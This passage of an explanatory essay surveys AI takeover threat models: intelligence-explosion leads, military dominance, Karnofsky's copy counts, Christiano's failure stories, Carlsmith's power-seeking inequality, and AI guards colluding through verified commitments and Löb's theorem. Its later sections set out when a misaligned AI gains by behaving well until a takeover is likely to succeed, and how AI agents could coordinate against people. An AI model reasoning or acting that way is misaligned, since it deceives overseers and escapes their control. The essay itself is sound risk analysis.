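A company that keeps its best model secret, though, gives up revenue that could have paid for chips, and competitors that sell theirs may outgrow it. Kokotajlo expected investors, a parent company or a government to be willing to cover the losses for a few years. That would be harder in a very fast-growing economy, because the sums needed to keep up would grow too.

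Selling a model exposes it to copying. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can give the new model some of the stronger one's abilities without repeating the research. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that America's adversaries can do this to the publicly released models the Pentagon relies on, without breaking into its systems.

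Theft could close a gap even faster. Kokotajlo reports that security experts at major AI companies have told him the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those companies. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb, because the spies could steal designs but not factories. Stolen model weights, however, are a finished product. Aschenbrenner argues that a country could use a stolen automated AI researcher to start its own intelligence explosion, though it would need plenty of chips to run many copies.

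The leader can also choose to give up some of its lead. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to be far enough ahead that they could stop for perhaps six months during an intelligence explosion to make their systems safer. But if a project is three months ahead and stops for six while its rivals continue, it ends up three months behind. Even developers who know their AI is misaligned may feel unable to spend long correcting it.

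Cotra considers preventing domination by keeping several companies level, but notes that a tighter race leaves less time for alignment and control. She prefers to require companies to sell any model they use internally. This would narrow the leader's advantage, since customers would have the same tools as its staff and competitors could distil the model. It wouldn't give anyone more time to find faults in the model.

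### Forethought's models of an intelligence explosion

If a leading company's own AI systems do most of its AI research, it could also depend much less on the public discoveries that help its rivals keep up.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, examines when a lead in time could concentrate power. It considers what happens as AI takes over the work of improving its own software, then designing better chips, and then physically producing them. It measures the possible gains in "effective compute", which counts software improvements as extra computing power.

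| Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain in effective compute | Who would have power over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | About 50% | 10^12 | Possibly one country or company |
| Software and chip design | Many months to introduce and print new chips | About 75% | 10^18 | The US and allies that make chips |
| Software, chip design and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% | 10^23, using energy captured on Earth | Many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

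These probabilities are rough estimates that leave out human obstacles such as regulation. The kind of explosion most likely to accelerate, which includes expanding chip production, also spreads power most widely. The chip supply chain runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and expanding production quickly would also take mines, power stations and builders. A software explosion needs none of these at first, so it gives the biggest advantage to whoever already has the most chips and the best algorithms.

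Whether a software explosion accelerates depends on how much improvement researchers get for their effort. Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that each doubling of research effort produces 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress speeds up if this number is above 1, because each improvement adds enough AI research to make the next one come sooner, and slows down if it is below 1.

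A calculation shows how much this number affects a lead. Suppose AI does all the research, the first doubling takes three months, and a rival follows the same path three months later without learning anything from the leader. If the number is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the one before, so the leader needs about 27 months to complete the roughly 40 doublings in a 10^12 gain in efficiency. At that point, the rival has completed about 18 doublings, and its software is around three million times less efficient than the leader's.

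At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last. The leader completes two doublings in a little under a year and is then only about 1.2 times as efficient as the rival. Both values are within the estimated range, so the same three-month lead might give the leader almost no advantage or might leave everyone else too far behind to catch up.

The calculation leaves out several things that would help the rival, including leaks and the time needed to train new models, now about three months. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, after which further progress depends on chips and factories. A rival three months behind could then reach the same level three months later, so the leader would have only a short time to use its advantage.

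But the explosion might also go further than Forethought's models suggest. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, its author agreed that the limits of software are much more uncertain than the model allowed, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

### Whether better technology wins wars

Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War of 1991 as evidence that a project far ahead of the others would be militarily dominant. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition's weapons were, by his estimate, 20 to 30 years more advanced. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 soldiers and 31 tanks. Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks.

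Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, because AI would greatly speed up military research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) similarly suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If that took five years, a project would need a lead of 12 to 18 months to match the coalition's advantage. A three-month lead would be worth only about five years of ordinary progress.

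By this comparison, the present gaps between leading companies are too small. But Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be enough during a very rapid intelligence explosion, because that might be the gap between a roughly human-level system and a substantially superhuman one. In that case, his argument depends less on the Gulf War and more on the kind of acceleration that Forethought considers as likely as not.

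The war is also a poor model of complete domination. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left the Iraqi government in power. In Afghanistan, the United States had a comparable technological advantage and still suffered a political defeat. In the more recent war on Iran, strategic air power failed even with the help of AI, according to *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026). All of these wars were attempts to make people comply. For a misaligned AI that only needed to stop people from interfering with it, destruction might be enough, and superior weapons are much better evidence of the ability to destroy than of the ability to make people comply.

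None of the opponents in these wars had nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. It would have to improve military capability very suddenly, since other countries could otherwise build their own systems and keep up. It would also have to prevent a nuclear-armed opponent from retaliating.

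Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligence could do this. It might use better sensors to find hidden submarines, tiny drones to sabotage missiles, or robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of advantage a strategic monopoly. They distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a country can subdue its opponents in other ways but still has to fear their nuclear weapons. An AI-designed cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure might provide subnuclear dominance, which, unlike a strategic monopoly, would not clearly be a DSA.

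### How a company could overpower a state

An AI company is tiny compared with the countries it would have to overcome. One reader of Kokotajlo's 2019 argument pointed out that a project spending a billion dollars a year accounts for about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy. It would have to double about 17 times to match the rest of the world, so a lead that would be decisive for a large country might be far too short for a company.

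Kokotajlo replied that small groups have often taken over large ones. By his rough estimate, Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population, and he ruled it three years later. A company also wouldn't have to fight the United States to take it over. In his review, Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the government through lobbying and activism, made unusually effective by its technology, probably after its own AI has taken over the company.

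Cotra describes how the government could become vulnerable without any such campaign. As criminals and foreign armies use AI, police, auditors and militaries increasingly need AI to protect people. If one company's system then becomes much better than all the others, nothing else may be good enough to defend against it, and Cotra writes that "we might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude."

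The company could sell its AI to the government while secretly training it to obey the chief executive, or keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that would threaten the American military. Cotra is writing about people who misuse obedient AI, and proposes that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders checking that they do. But a misaligned AI in the same position wouldn't need the chief executive's cooperation.

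### Whether rivals would act first

Other countries may try to stop the leader before it finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that saw a rival approaching a strategic monopoly to sabotage the rival's project, perhaps by corrupting a training run through a cyberattack or, in an extreme case, by bombing the data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, in which any attacker can expect retaliation. As a partial precedent, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

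Sabotage, or the threat of it, could work against a misaligned AI even if its developers trusted it and nobody outside the project knew it was misaligned. Rivals have a reason to interfere whether or not the developers keep control of a superintelligence. If they lose control, it endangers every country, and if they keep it, their government may be able to dictate terms to the others.

This can succeed only if the rivals notice the project in time and know where it is running. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites could easily spot a large government compound in the desert. A software explosion inside a company's existing data centres would be much less visible.

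Katzke and Futerman argue that a country could race to superintelligence without serious danger of war only if its rivals were unaware of what superintelligence could do, unaware of the project, or confident that they could win the race themselves. The third condition requires the race to be close. A decisive lead is therefore the most likely to provoke an attack, if other countries can see it.

Fear of falling behind could instead make each country more reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of their AI if they thought the alternative was submitting to a rival. The threat of sabotage restrains them only if they believe the rival would carry it out.

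### Military equipment that software cannot seize

A lead in software is less of an advantage against an army that is harder to hack. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues from his experience as an American army officer that seizing military power is much harder than many AI safety researchers think. He commanded a company with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the entire internet and power grid.

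The American military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Most of its equipment is under guard, disconnected from the internet, and useless without people to operate it. Most of the drones it calls AI-enabled have human pilots and use narrow AI rather than general-purpose models. Soldiers also have to switch on the small drones and launch the larger ones from catapults.

Steckler considers three ways for an AI to overcome such a force:

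- It could take control of the military's own weapons.
- It could build an arsenal, using automated factories or human workers it had persuaded to help.
- It could get political or military leaders to order their forces to stand down, through threats or persuasion.

An AI could take the military's weapons only if the military first replaced much of its equipment with machines that AI can operate. Steckler expects that replacement to be slow. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, decades after machine guns had made them obsolete, and the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. He accepts that an AI could overcome any single obstacle, but thinks it unlikely to overcome all of them.

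In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish more generally between capability and power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people can limit how much of it they give to a capable AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how soon it has its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

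These arguments apply most clearly to power that an AI can get only if people hand it over. Slow procurement can keep an AI out of a helicopter for many years. It offers less protection against an AI that takes access for itself, as the models in the July 2026 incident did, or one that persuades a general. Steckler's third route doesn't require the AI to operate any military equipment.

### How militaries might come to depend on AI

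Those who expect a takeover by force often agree that AI couldn't do it with today's equipment. The LessWrong post *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, which Steckler cites as a summary of such scenarios, is about machines that armies may adopt later. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that armies might adopt them despite the danger because a force without AI would be no match for one with it. Each step towards automation could therefore look sensible, until the country could no longer defend itself without AI.

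Militaries have begun to use AI for planning. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada that worked on courses of action, the alternative plans that staff prepare for a commander. NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System was fully operational, according to *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). NATO headquarters had used the system in exercises to follow events and help with decisions.

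These examples don't contradict Steckler's main point, because they don't show armies giving up control of their weapons. But they suggest that AI may affect what commanders believe long before it can fire anything. A misaligned system with that influence might hide an attack or exaggerate the losses from resisting one. Officers could still check its reports against other information, unless they relied on the same AI for that too.

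The timing of takeoff also matters in Steckler's argument in a way it doesn't in Bostrom's. A very fast takeoff gives the leader its greatest advantage over rival developers, but leaves its AI facing an army still made up mostly of people and disconnected machines. The AI would have to build its own weapons or win over the people in charge. A slow takeoff gives the army time to automate, but also gives other developers time to catch up.

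Cotra's scenario avoids this problem if armed forces come to depend on AI before one company pulls ahead. They could adopt AI over several years while the leading companies remained roughly level, and the dependence would seem safe because they could always change supplier. Then one company's AI could begin to improve much faster than the rest, when the armed forces could no longer manage without AI.

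## The contest between humans and many comparable AI systems

Suppose several developers stay roughly level, each runs many AI systems, and no single system could defeat the rest. Bostrom's argument for expecting one dominant AI would fail, but people could still lose a distributed contest, in which they compete for power with many AI systems of comparable capability. Carlsmith argued in 2021 that the main danger is nearly all humans permanently losing power, whether to one AI system or to many that also compete with each other.

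### What the chimpanzee comparison gets right and wrong

In Carlsmith's example, chimpanzees have lost power to humans even though no single human rules the world. Loggers, farmers, poachers and conservationists pursue their own, often conflicting aims, and the chimpanzees have no say in the result.

Human dominance over other species is good evidence that competing agents can dominate another group even if none of them defeats the rest. It is weaker evidence that the more intelligent group always ends up in charge. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A single human with no tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human dominance may owe as much to accumulated culture and technology as to individual intelligence. That is only partly reassuring, because AI systems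 learn from what people have written, so they start with much of that culture.

A more important flaw in the comparison is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people decide how to train AI systems, how many to run and what to connect them to. People also start out with all the property, chips and weapons. A closer comparison would be chimpanzees that had bred the first humans and kept them in enclosures. Those chimpanzees would have had a much better chance against the humans, at least until they came to rely on them for food and defence.

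Carlsmith thinks the human position would become tenuous if two conditions held together:

1. Nearly all of the most capable AI systems are seeking power in misaligned ways.
2. Those systems drive and control most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth.

If most capable AI systems were untrustworthy but people didn't depend on them heavily, people could manage without them. If people did depend heavily on AI but most capable systems were trustworthy, people could use those systems against the few that weren't. Most capable systems could end up untrustworthy if nobody found an alignment method that was affordable and kept working as AI improved. Heavy dependence could come from ordinary business decisions. *Tales of Takeover in CCF-World* describes a continuous but fast takeoff in which people hand over big parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants with nearly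 human abilities.

A misaligned system that sought power would not automatically gain it. An AI that could have broken into any bank in 2021 might fail against the security of its own time, which other AI systems would have helped build. It might outperform every individual expert and still lose to a large organisation with good tools. Carlsmith lists many things it might need, including computing power, money, secrecy and automated factories, and all of them may be hard to get. Chips are expensive and in demand, and a factory is difficult to hide.

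Opposition to a misaligned AI may be weak if nobody sees a reason to oppose it. The AI could gain much of its power by selling useful goods and services, and its customers would be helping it.

### How likely correction is to fail

In Carlsmith's six-step argument, this contest decides the fifth step, the one to which he gave a 40 percent chance. The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth step is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas. That is a long way from disempowering everyone, and he thought a slow takeoff would leave room to recover. He also thought that a world in which things had gone so wrong would be in serious trouble. His overall figure is the product of his estimates for the six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it:

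65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, asked a number of people to review the report. For the fifth step, the philosopher David Thorstad estimated 0.5 percent, Leopold Aschenbrenner 20, the philosopher Ben Levinstein 50, the forecaster Eli Lifland 80 and Daniel Kokotajlo 95. In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, estimated 5 percent.

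The overall risk estimate depends heavily on this one number. With Carlsmith's other five estimates unchanged, the superforecasters' 5 percent would lower it to about 0.6 percent, and Kokotajlo's 95 percent would raise it to about 12 percent.

Aschenbrenner thought correction would be relatively easy because defenders would have several AI systems of their own, better cybersecurity and control over computing power. He made exceptions for a very rapid takeoff and for many AIs deceiving people over a long period. His later essays, which predict "complete dominance" for whoever has superintelligence, are mostly about a very rapid takeoff, so they contradict his review less than they seem to.

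Kokotajlo thought people might never get a suitable warning shot and doubted that they would respond well to one. Nate Soares argued that only AI within a narrow range of capability could do enormous damage and still be weak enough to correct. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long people would have between the first serious failure and an irreversible one.

The estimates are not strictly comparable, because each reviewer had to imagine a world in which the first four steps had already happened. A reviewer who thought those steps very unlikely might have imagined a very unusual one. The philosopher David Wallace, for example, gave only a 10 percent chance that the necessary AI would exist by 2070, but a 75 percent chance that correction would fail if the damage had begun.

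### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

AI systems might not need to be more intelligent than people to defeat them. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that systems with roughly human abilities could win by outnumbering people.

His argument depends on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He supposed that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would arrive around 2036. It would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run the finished model for

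10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. They would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and outnumber the American armed forces more than a hundred to one. Each could have the skills of a highly paid scientist or programmer. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and research how to fit more copies onto each chip.

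Karnofsky compared a contest between humans and many comparable AI systems to hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. They would have no bodies on Earth, but they could pay or persuade people to act for them. He also expected the AIs to find ways to protect some of their servers from being shut down. He thought competition between AI companies wouldn't protect humans if the AIs on every side worked together against them.

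He assumed that the copies would want to overthrow humanity and would cooperate. So the argument is about what such a population could do, and is not a reason to expect one to form.

Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies assumed that running each copy takes a fixed amount of computation, but by the end of 2026 developers had found that a model can often solve harder problems if it does much more computation on each one. If matching an expert took a thousand times as much computation as he assumed, the number of copies would fall to 300,000. If efficiency then improved twentyfold every year, the number would return to 300 million in a little over two years. The first AI systems as good as top experts may therefore be scarce, though perhaps only briefly.

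Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) uses OpenAI's hardware to estimate that the company's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A person thinking at a normal speed gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5, then a leading model, needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. By that measure, the output was equal to that of 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

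Epoch AI combines the two methods and estimates about 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run each copy would give about 1.2 million copies on the same hardware. That falls within Epoch AI's interval, so his conversion from computing power to workers was not obviously too generous.

The bigger difficulty is that these AI workers can't do everything a human employee does. Epoch AI counts workers only for tasks that AI could already perform, so its 7 million AI workers could not have replaced 7 million employees. Karnofsky imagined a system that could do everything a remote worker does, but AI abilities have developed unevenly. Even in software, the best public models fail about half the time on tasks at the limit of their METR time horizons. A population of such models might write an enormous amount of software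 but be unable to run a secret campaign for a year without a serious mistake.

People might also struggle to put so many new AI workers to use. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* doubts that anyone knows how to manage hundreds of millions of them arriving within about a year, or that they would be useful outside certain kinds of work. This objection is weaker now that companies run large teams of AI agents. Karnofsky's AI workforce could arrive through upgrades to models that companies already know how to use and that already have access to company systems.

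Tom Davidson, as quoted in *Counting AGIs*, expected a company to be able to run 3 million copies of GPT-5 at once and 30 million of GPT-6. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies on 6 percent of its computing power. Each would think 50 times as fast as a person, so together they would match the thinking of 50 million people who never slept. AI systems could therefore make up for a smaller population with speed and skill.

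Large numbers alone would not give AI systems military force. A million remote programmers, for example, couldn't fly one of Steckler's helicopters. Numbers would help AI systems most if people had already automated the factories and weapons.

### Christiano's two ways to fail

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano suggests two ways people might lose control of AI. He thinks the usual picture, in which one malicious AI surprises its creators, is probably wrong.

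In the first, AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that people can measure. A police force may want to prevent crime, but it is easier to train an AI to reduce the number of reported crimes. The AI might do this partly by catching criminals and partly by discouraging victims from reporting crimes. People could notice this and choose a better measure. But as the systems grew more complicated, people would need AI to find the problems too, and would have to train that AI on some other measure. Companies would keep reporting profits and citizens would keep reporting that they felt safe, so there might never be a point at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

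In the second, some systems come to want influence, either for its own sake or as a means to another goal. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that wants influence has good reason to perform well because doing so earns it more responsibility. If people give more power to systems that seem trustworthy, it also has reason to seem trustworthy. To catch such a system, an inspector has to understand something the system doesn't. Once AI systems can outthink people, the inspectors must be AI systems too, and training may have given them the same desire for influence.

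These systems would behave well as long as good behaviour was useful to them. That could change once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at around the same time. Christiano expects this to happen during a war, natural disaster or cyberattack. People could also lose control without bloodshed, if generals gave orders and the automated army did not follow them.

He is unsure how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Training gradually modifies systems that already perform well, so a system might learn roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to fake them. The scenario assumes that people have time to deploy AI throughout society. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects the same problems to arise inside one AI laboratory.

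In 2021, Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin compared seven takeover scenarios by how suddenly AI improves, how many systems take over, and where the misaligned goals come from. A system may pursue a badly chosen training objective, or it may learn a different goal during training.

| Scenario | Sudden jump in capability? | How many take over | Source of the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One | Either |
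| Flash economy | Yes | Many | Training objective |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | No | Many | Training objective |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | No | Many | Training objective |
| Production web | No | Many | Training objective |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | No | Many | Goal learned in training |
| Soft takeoff leading to DSA | No | One | Either |

"Brain in a box" is the older picture of a single AI that rapidly becomes superintelligent. In the flash economy, takeoff is just as sudden, but several systems become superintelligent within months and agree to divide up the Earth and space. People get free housing and plentiful food in the first year and are completely dependent on the machines by the second. In Kokotajlo's scenario, shown in the last row, one project wins despite a gradual takeoff. The speed of takeoff therefore doesn't by itself determine whether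 there is one winner or many.

Clarke and Martin also noticed that better training objectives may make the eventual outcome less terrible but may also bring fewer warning shots to prompt correction. AI trained on a crude objective, such as maximising production, will cause obvious accidents early on, whereas AI trained to make the world look good by a wide range of human measures will cause fewer accidents that people notice.

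Most of these scenarios involve many systems, but that doesn't make takeover by many systems more likely. Writers may have invented more variations on a newer idea. In a survey of AI safety and governance researchers, respondents attributed about half of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI to just three scenarios: the brain in a box and the two parts of *What failure looks like*.

### When an AI would attempt a takeover

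Whether AI systems could take over is a separate question from whether they would try. Carlsmith distinguishes power-seeking by one AI from power-seeking by several, which may or may not coordinate. This gives three kinds of decisive strategic advantage:

- Unilateral DSA: one AI agent could take over without help from other AI agents.
- Coordination DSA: a set of AI agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate.
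- Correlation DSA: humans would lose power if a set of AI agents all sought it within some period, even without coordinating.

An AI with a unilateral DSA has an easy decision, but one that might fail has much more to consider. Carlsmith compares the second kind of AI to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to abandon her life and live abroad under a false identity. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she objects to lying and stealing, what would happen if the police caught her, and how much she likes her job.

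*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) applies the same considerations to an AI. Written as an inequality, the AI has reason to attempt a takeover rather than behave if

p(W − C) + (1 − p)F > B

Here p is its chance of success, W is the value it places on the power it would win, and C is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way. F is the value it places on a failed attempt, and B is the value of the best it could do by behaving. If winning is better than failing, it should try only when

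p > (B − F) / (W − C − F)

The numbers below are invented, but they show how much the answer can change:

| Case | W | C | F | B | Chance of success it would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 10 | −100 | 50 | 79% |
| It is happier with its ordinary work | 100 | 10 | −100 | 80 | 95% |
| It expects developers to replace its goals soon | 100 | 10 | −100 | −80 | 11% |
| It would lose little by failing | 100 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 20% |
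| It would have to share the gains equally with another AI | 50 | 10 | −100 | 50 | It would never try |

If an AI is nearly certain to succeed in taking power, the consequences of failure hardly affect its decision. An AI with many easy routes to power can choose one it has little objection to, so C may be close to zero. Even a slight preference for more power is then enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. This is less absurd if a takeover involves almost no risk or effort.

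An AI that is almost sure to win also has little reason to wait. In the starting case, an immediate attempt with a 99 percent chance of success is worth about 88 to the AI. Suppose waiting a year would guarantee success unless developers first discovered the AI's goals and retrained it, which has a 10 percent chance of happening. If the AI considers retraining as bad as a failed attempt, waiting is worth only 71, so the AI does better by acting now.

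If the AI's present chance of success were 80 percent, an attempt now would be worth 52, slightly more than behaving. But if waiting would raise that chance to 95 percent, with the same risk of discovery, waiting would be worth about 62. The AI should therefore behave for another year, and its developers would see the good conduct they would expect from an aligned system.

Other AI systems can change how much a misaligned AI stands to gain from attempting a takeover. Opponents reduce its chance of success, partners take a share of the gains, and a war between AIs might damage whatever they were fighting over. These effects all favour continued good behaviour. But Carlsmith notes that other misaligned systems might disrupt civilisation so badly that a system which had been behaving well would no longer gain much by doing so. A world with many AI systems could therefore discourage takeover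 attempts for years and then encourage several at once.

Developers can also influence an AI's decision about whether to seek power without making it perfectly aligned or completely powerless. Carlsmith compares this to how societies prevent crime, both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Even an imperfect dislike of deception could be enough to deter an AI from an attempt that would probably fail. It would help much less against an AI that could easily gain power without deceiving anyone.

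A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* doubts that this balance would hold once an AI was capable enough to help build its successors. People would have to reward the AI fairly for its help, and the commenter sees no promising way for them to check such a large amount of advanced work. The inequality also assumes that the AI is roughly rational when it weighs its options. An AI that overestimated its chances might try to gain power too early, which would be dangerous but might also give people a warning.

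### Whether aligned AI systems would restore the balance

An obvious objection is that people would have AI on their side too. Levinstein made a similar point in his review when he asked for more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems. *The Polarity Problem* argues that multipolar scenarios tend to be safer than unipolar ones.

Probability gives some support to this view. Suppose each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one AI dominates the world, there is a 10 percent chance that it is aligned. If ten comparable systems share power and their chances are independent, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one of them is aligned:

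1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

But developers use similar training methods, so the chances are unlikely to be independent. If a flaw in one system always appeared in all ten, the figure would fall back to 10 percent. One aligned system would also have only a tenth of the power, and nine misaligned ones might outweigh it even if they fought among themselves.

Whether the aligned systems are together strong enough to stop the misaligned ones depends partly on what Carlsmith calls the alignment tax, the extra cost or lost capability that comes with making a system safe. If aligned AI costs 25 percent more for the same work, a defender with the same budget as an attacker gets 20 percent less work done. The gap could also grow over time. If misaligned systems doubled their resources each year and aligned ones increased theirs by only 80 percent, aligned systems that started with half the total would have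 about 37 percent after five years.

Carlsmith notes that defence may be easier than attack in some areas, so a weaker AI could hold off a stronger one there. People would also start with most of the world's infrastructure and legal authority. A bank that could delay every large payment by a day might need only moderately good AI to block a suspicious transfer, but a day would be far too long for an army to respond to a missile attack.

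People would also have to know which systems were on their side. A misaligned AI that expected a better chance to act against people later would do good work as a security guard until then, and people might give it more authority as a result. If they couldn't tell aligned systems from misaligned ones, adding more AI guards could strengthen either side. Developers would need evidence beyond good behaviour, such as results from a reliable method of examining a model's goals directly.

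Carlsmith hopes to prevent a unilateral DSA, and he thinks the world may well do so, but mainly because other powerful AI systems would be there to resist any single AI. This is a problem because, if people cannot restrain the strongest AI without those other systems, they are also vulnerable to the whole group. Preventing a takeover by one AI this way may therefore make people more dependent on the other systems.

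Carlsmith suggests giving some defensive work to AI systems that don't make plans of their own or care about anything beyond the immediate task. Looking for hidden flaws in code, for example, does not seem to require long-term goals. An AI that cared only about finishing such a check would have little use for power that came later.

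## Whether AI systems would check one another or combine

AI systems that don't plan probably couldn't do all of the defensive work, because stopping an AI attacker that changes its methods as it goes may require another AI that can plan. People would then rely on some AI agents to hold back others, which works only if the agents don't join forces.

### How guards could become a coalition

Carlsmith's argument for worrying about this has five steps:

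1. At some point, developers build an AI agent so powerful that only other powerful AI agents can stop it from taking over.
2. People use those other agents to hold it back.
3. The powerful agent and its guards together have enough power to overcome everyone else.
4. They are able to coordinate.
5. They therefore have a coordination DSA, so they could take over if they all chose to.

He thinks the first step is likely if AI development does not slow down. It may take a superintelligent security system to stop a superintelligent hacker, and a country facing an army run by AI may want one of its own.

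The fourth step doesn't follow from the first three. Guards can be strong enough to restrain an AI and still have no private way to talk to it. If people monitor every channel between the agents, a group powerful enough to take over may be unable to coordinate a takeover. Carlsmith thinks blocking coordination could be an important defence against AIs somewhat more capable than people. He is less hopeful about highly superintelligent AIs that work in settings people can't understand.

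A coordination DSA also isn't a takeover, because the agents still have to choose to use it. Suppose that power simply adds up, and that one AI has 40 units, three AI guards have 20 each, and people have 30. The first AI could defeat people if they had no guards, but people and the guards together have 90 units. If one guard joins the first AI, the two have 60 units against 70 and still lose. If two guards join it, the three have 80 against 50 and win.

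Now suppose people raise their own strength to 65. They no longer need the guards to stop the first AI, but all four AIs together still have 100 units. Making people strong enough to resist any single AI doesn't rule out a takeover by a group, but it makes one harder, because the first AI now needs all three guards to join it instead of two.

### Restraints other than AI agents

Carlsmith describes several ways people could build up that strength. Besides AI that makes no plans, he suggests technology whose workings people can verify for themselves, fields where defence is easier than attack, and human labour, which might one day include whole brain emulations (software copies of human brains).

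How much easier defence would have to be is the subject of a model in *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. In the model, the first powerful AI prepares an attack on its rivals while the second prepares a defence. The first AI ends up dominant if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the lag is 15 days. The second AI is ready on day 18 and survives. If an attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the second AI has no chance to defend itself.

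The model assumes that takeoff takes the same time for both AIs, so its length does not affect the result. Bostrom's argument compares the leader's lead with the length of takeoff, whereas in this model the lead matters relative to how long an attack takes.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attacks will often be quicker to prepare than defences. In cybersecurity, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side has the resources to find one flaw, they will probably find different ones, in which case the attack succeeds. The advantage may pass to the defender once it has the resources to find and fix nearly all the flaws.

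But the model is about whether a second AI can protect itself. An AI that survives an attack by its rival hasn't necessarily protected any people, and it may later become the rival's partner.

### Why AI systems might combine

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity, and predicts that they would cooperate with each other but not with people. To cooperate, each would only have to do better from a deal than from a fight. For example, two AIs that both expected people to shut them down might prefer to remove the people and toss a coin for control of the future.

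A deal like this requires trust, since either AI could break its promise once people were out of the way. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences could solve this problem by reasoning about each other's code. In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that let a dangerous design through. If the checker could verify that commitment, it would have a reason to approve the design. People couldn't make a similar deal, because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

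*Proof of Collusion* describes a mathematical version of this idea that works even if the agents have different designs and goals. In this version, two programs can read each other's code, and each follows the rule "cooperate if you can prove that the other will cooperate". This looks circular, as though each would wait for the other forever.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. It states that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The theorem therefore implies that the statement is provable, so both programs cooperate.

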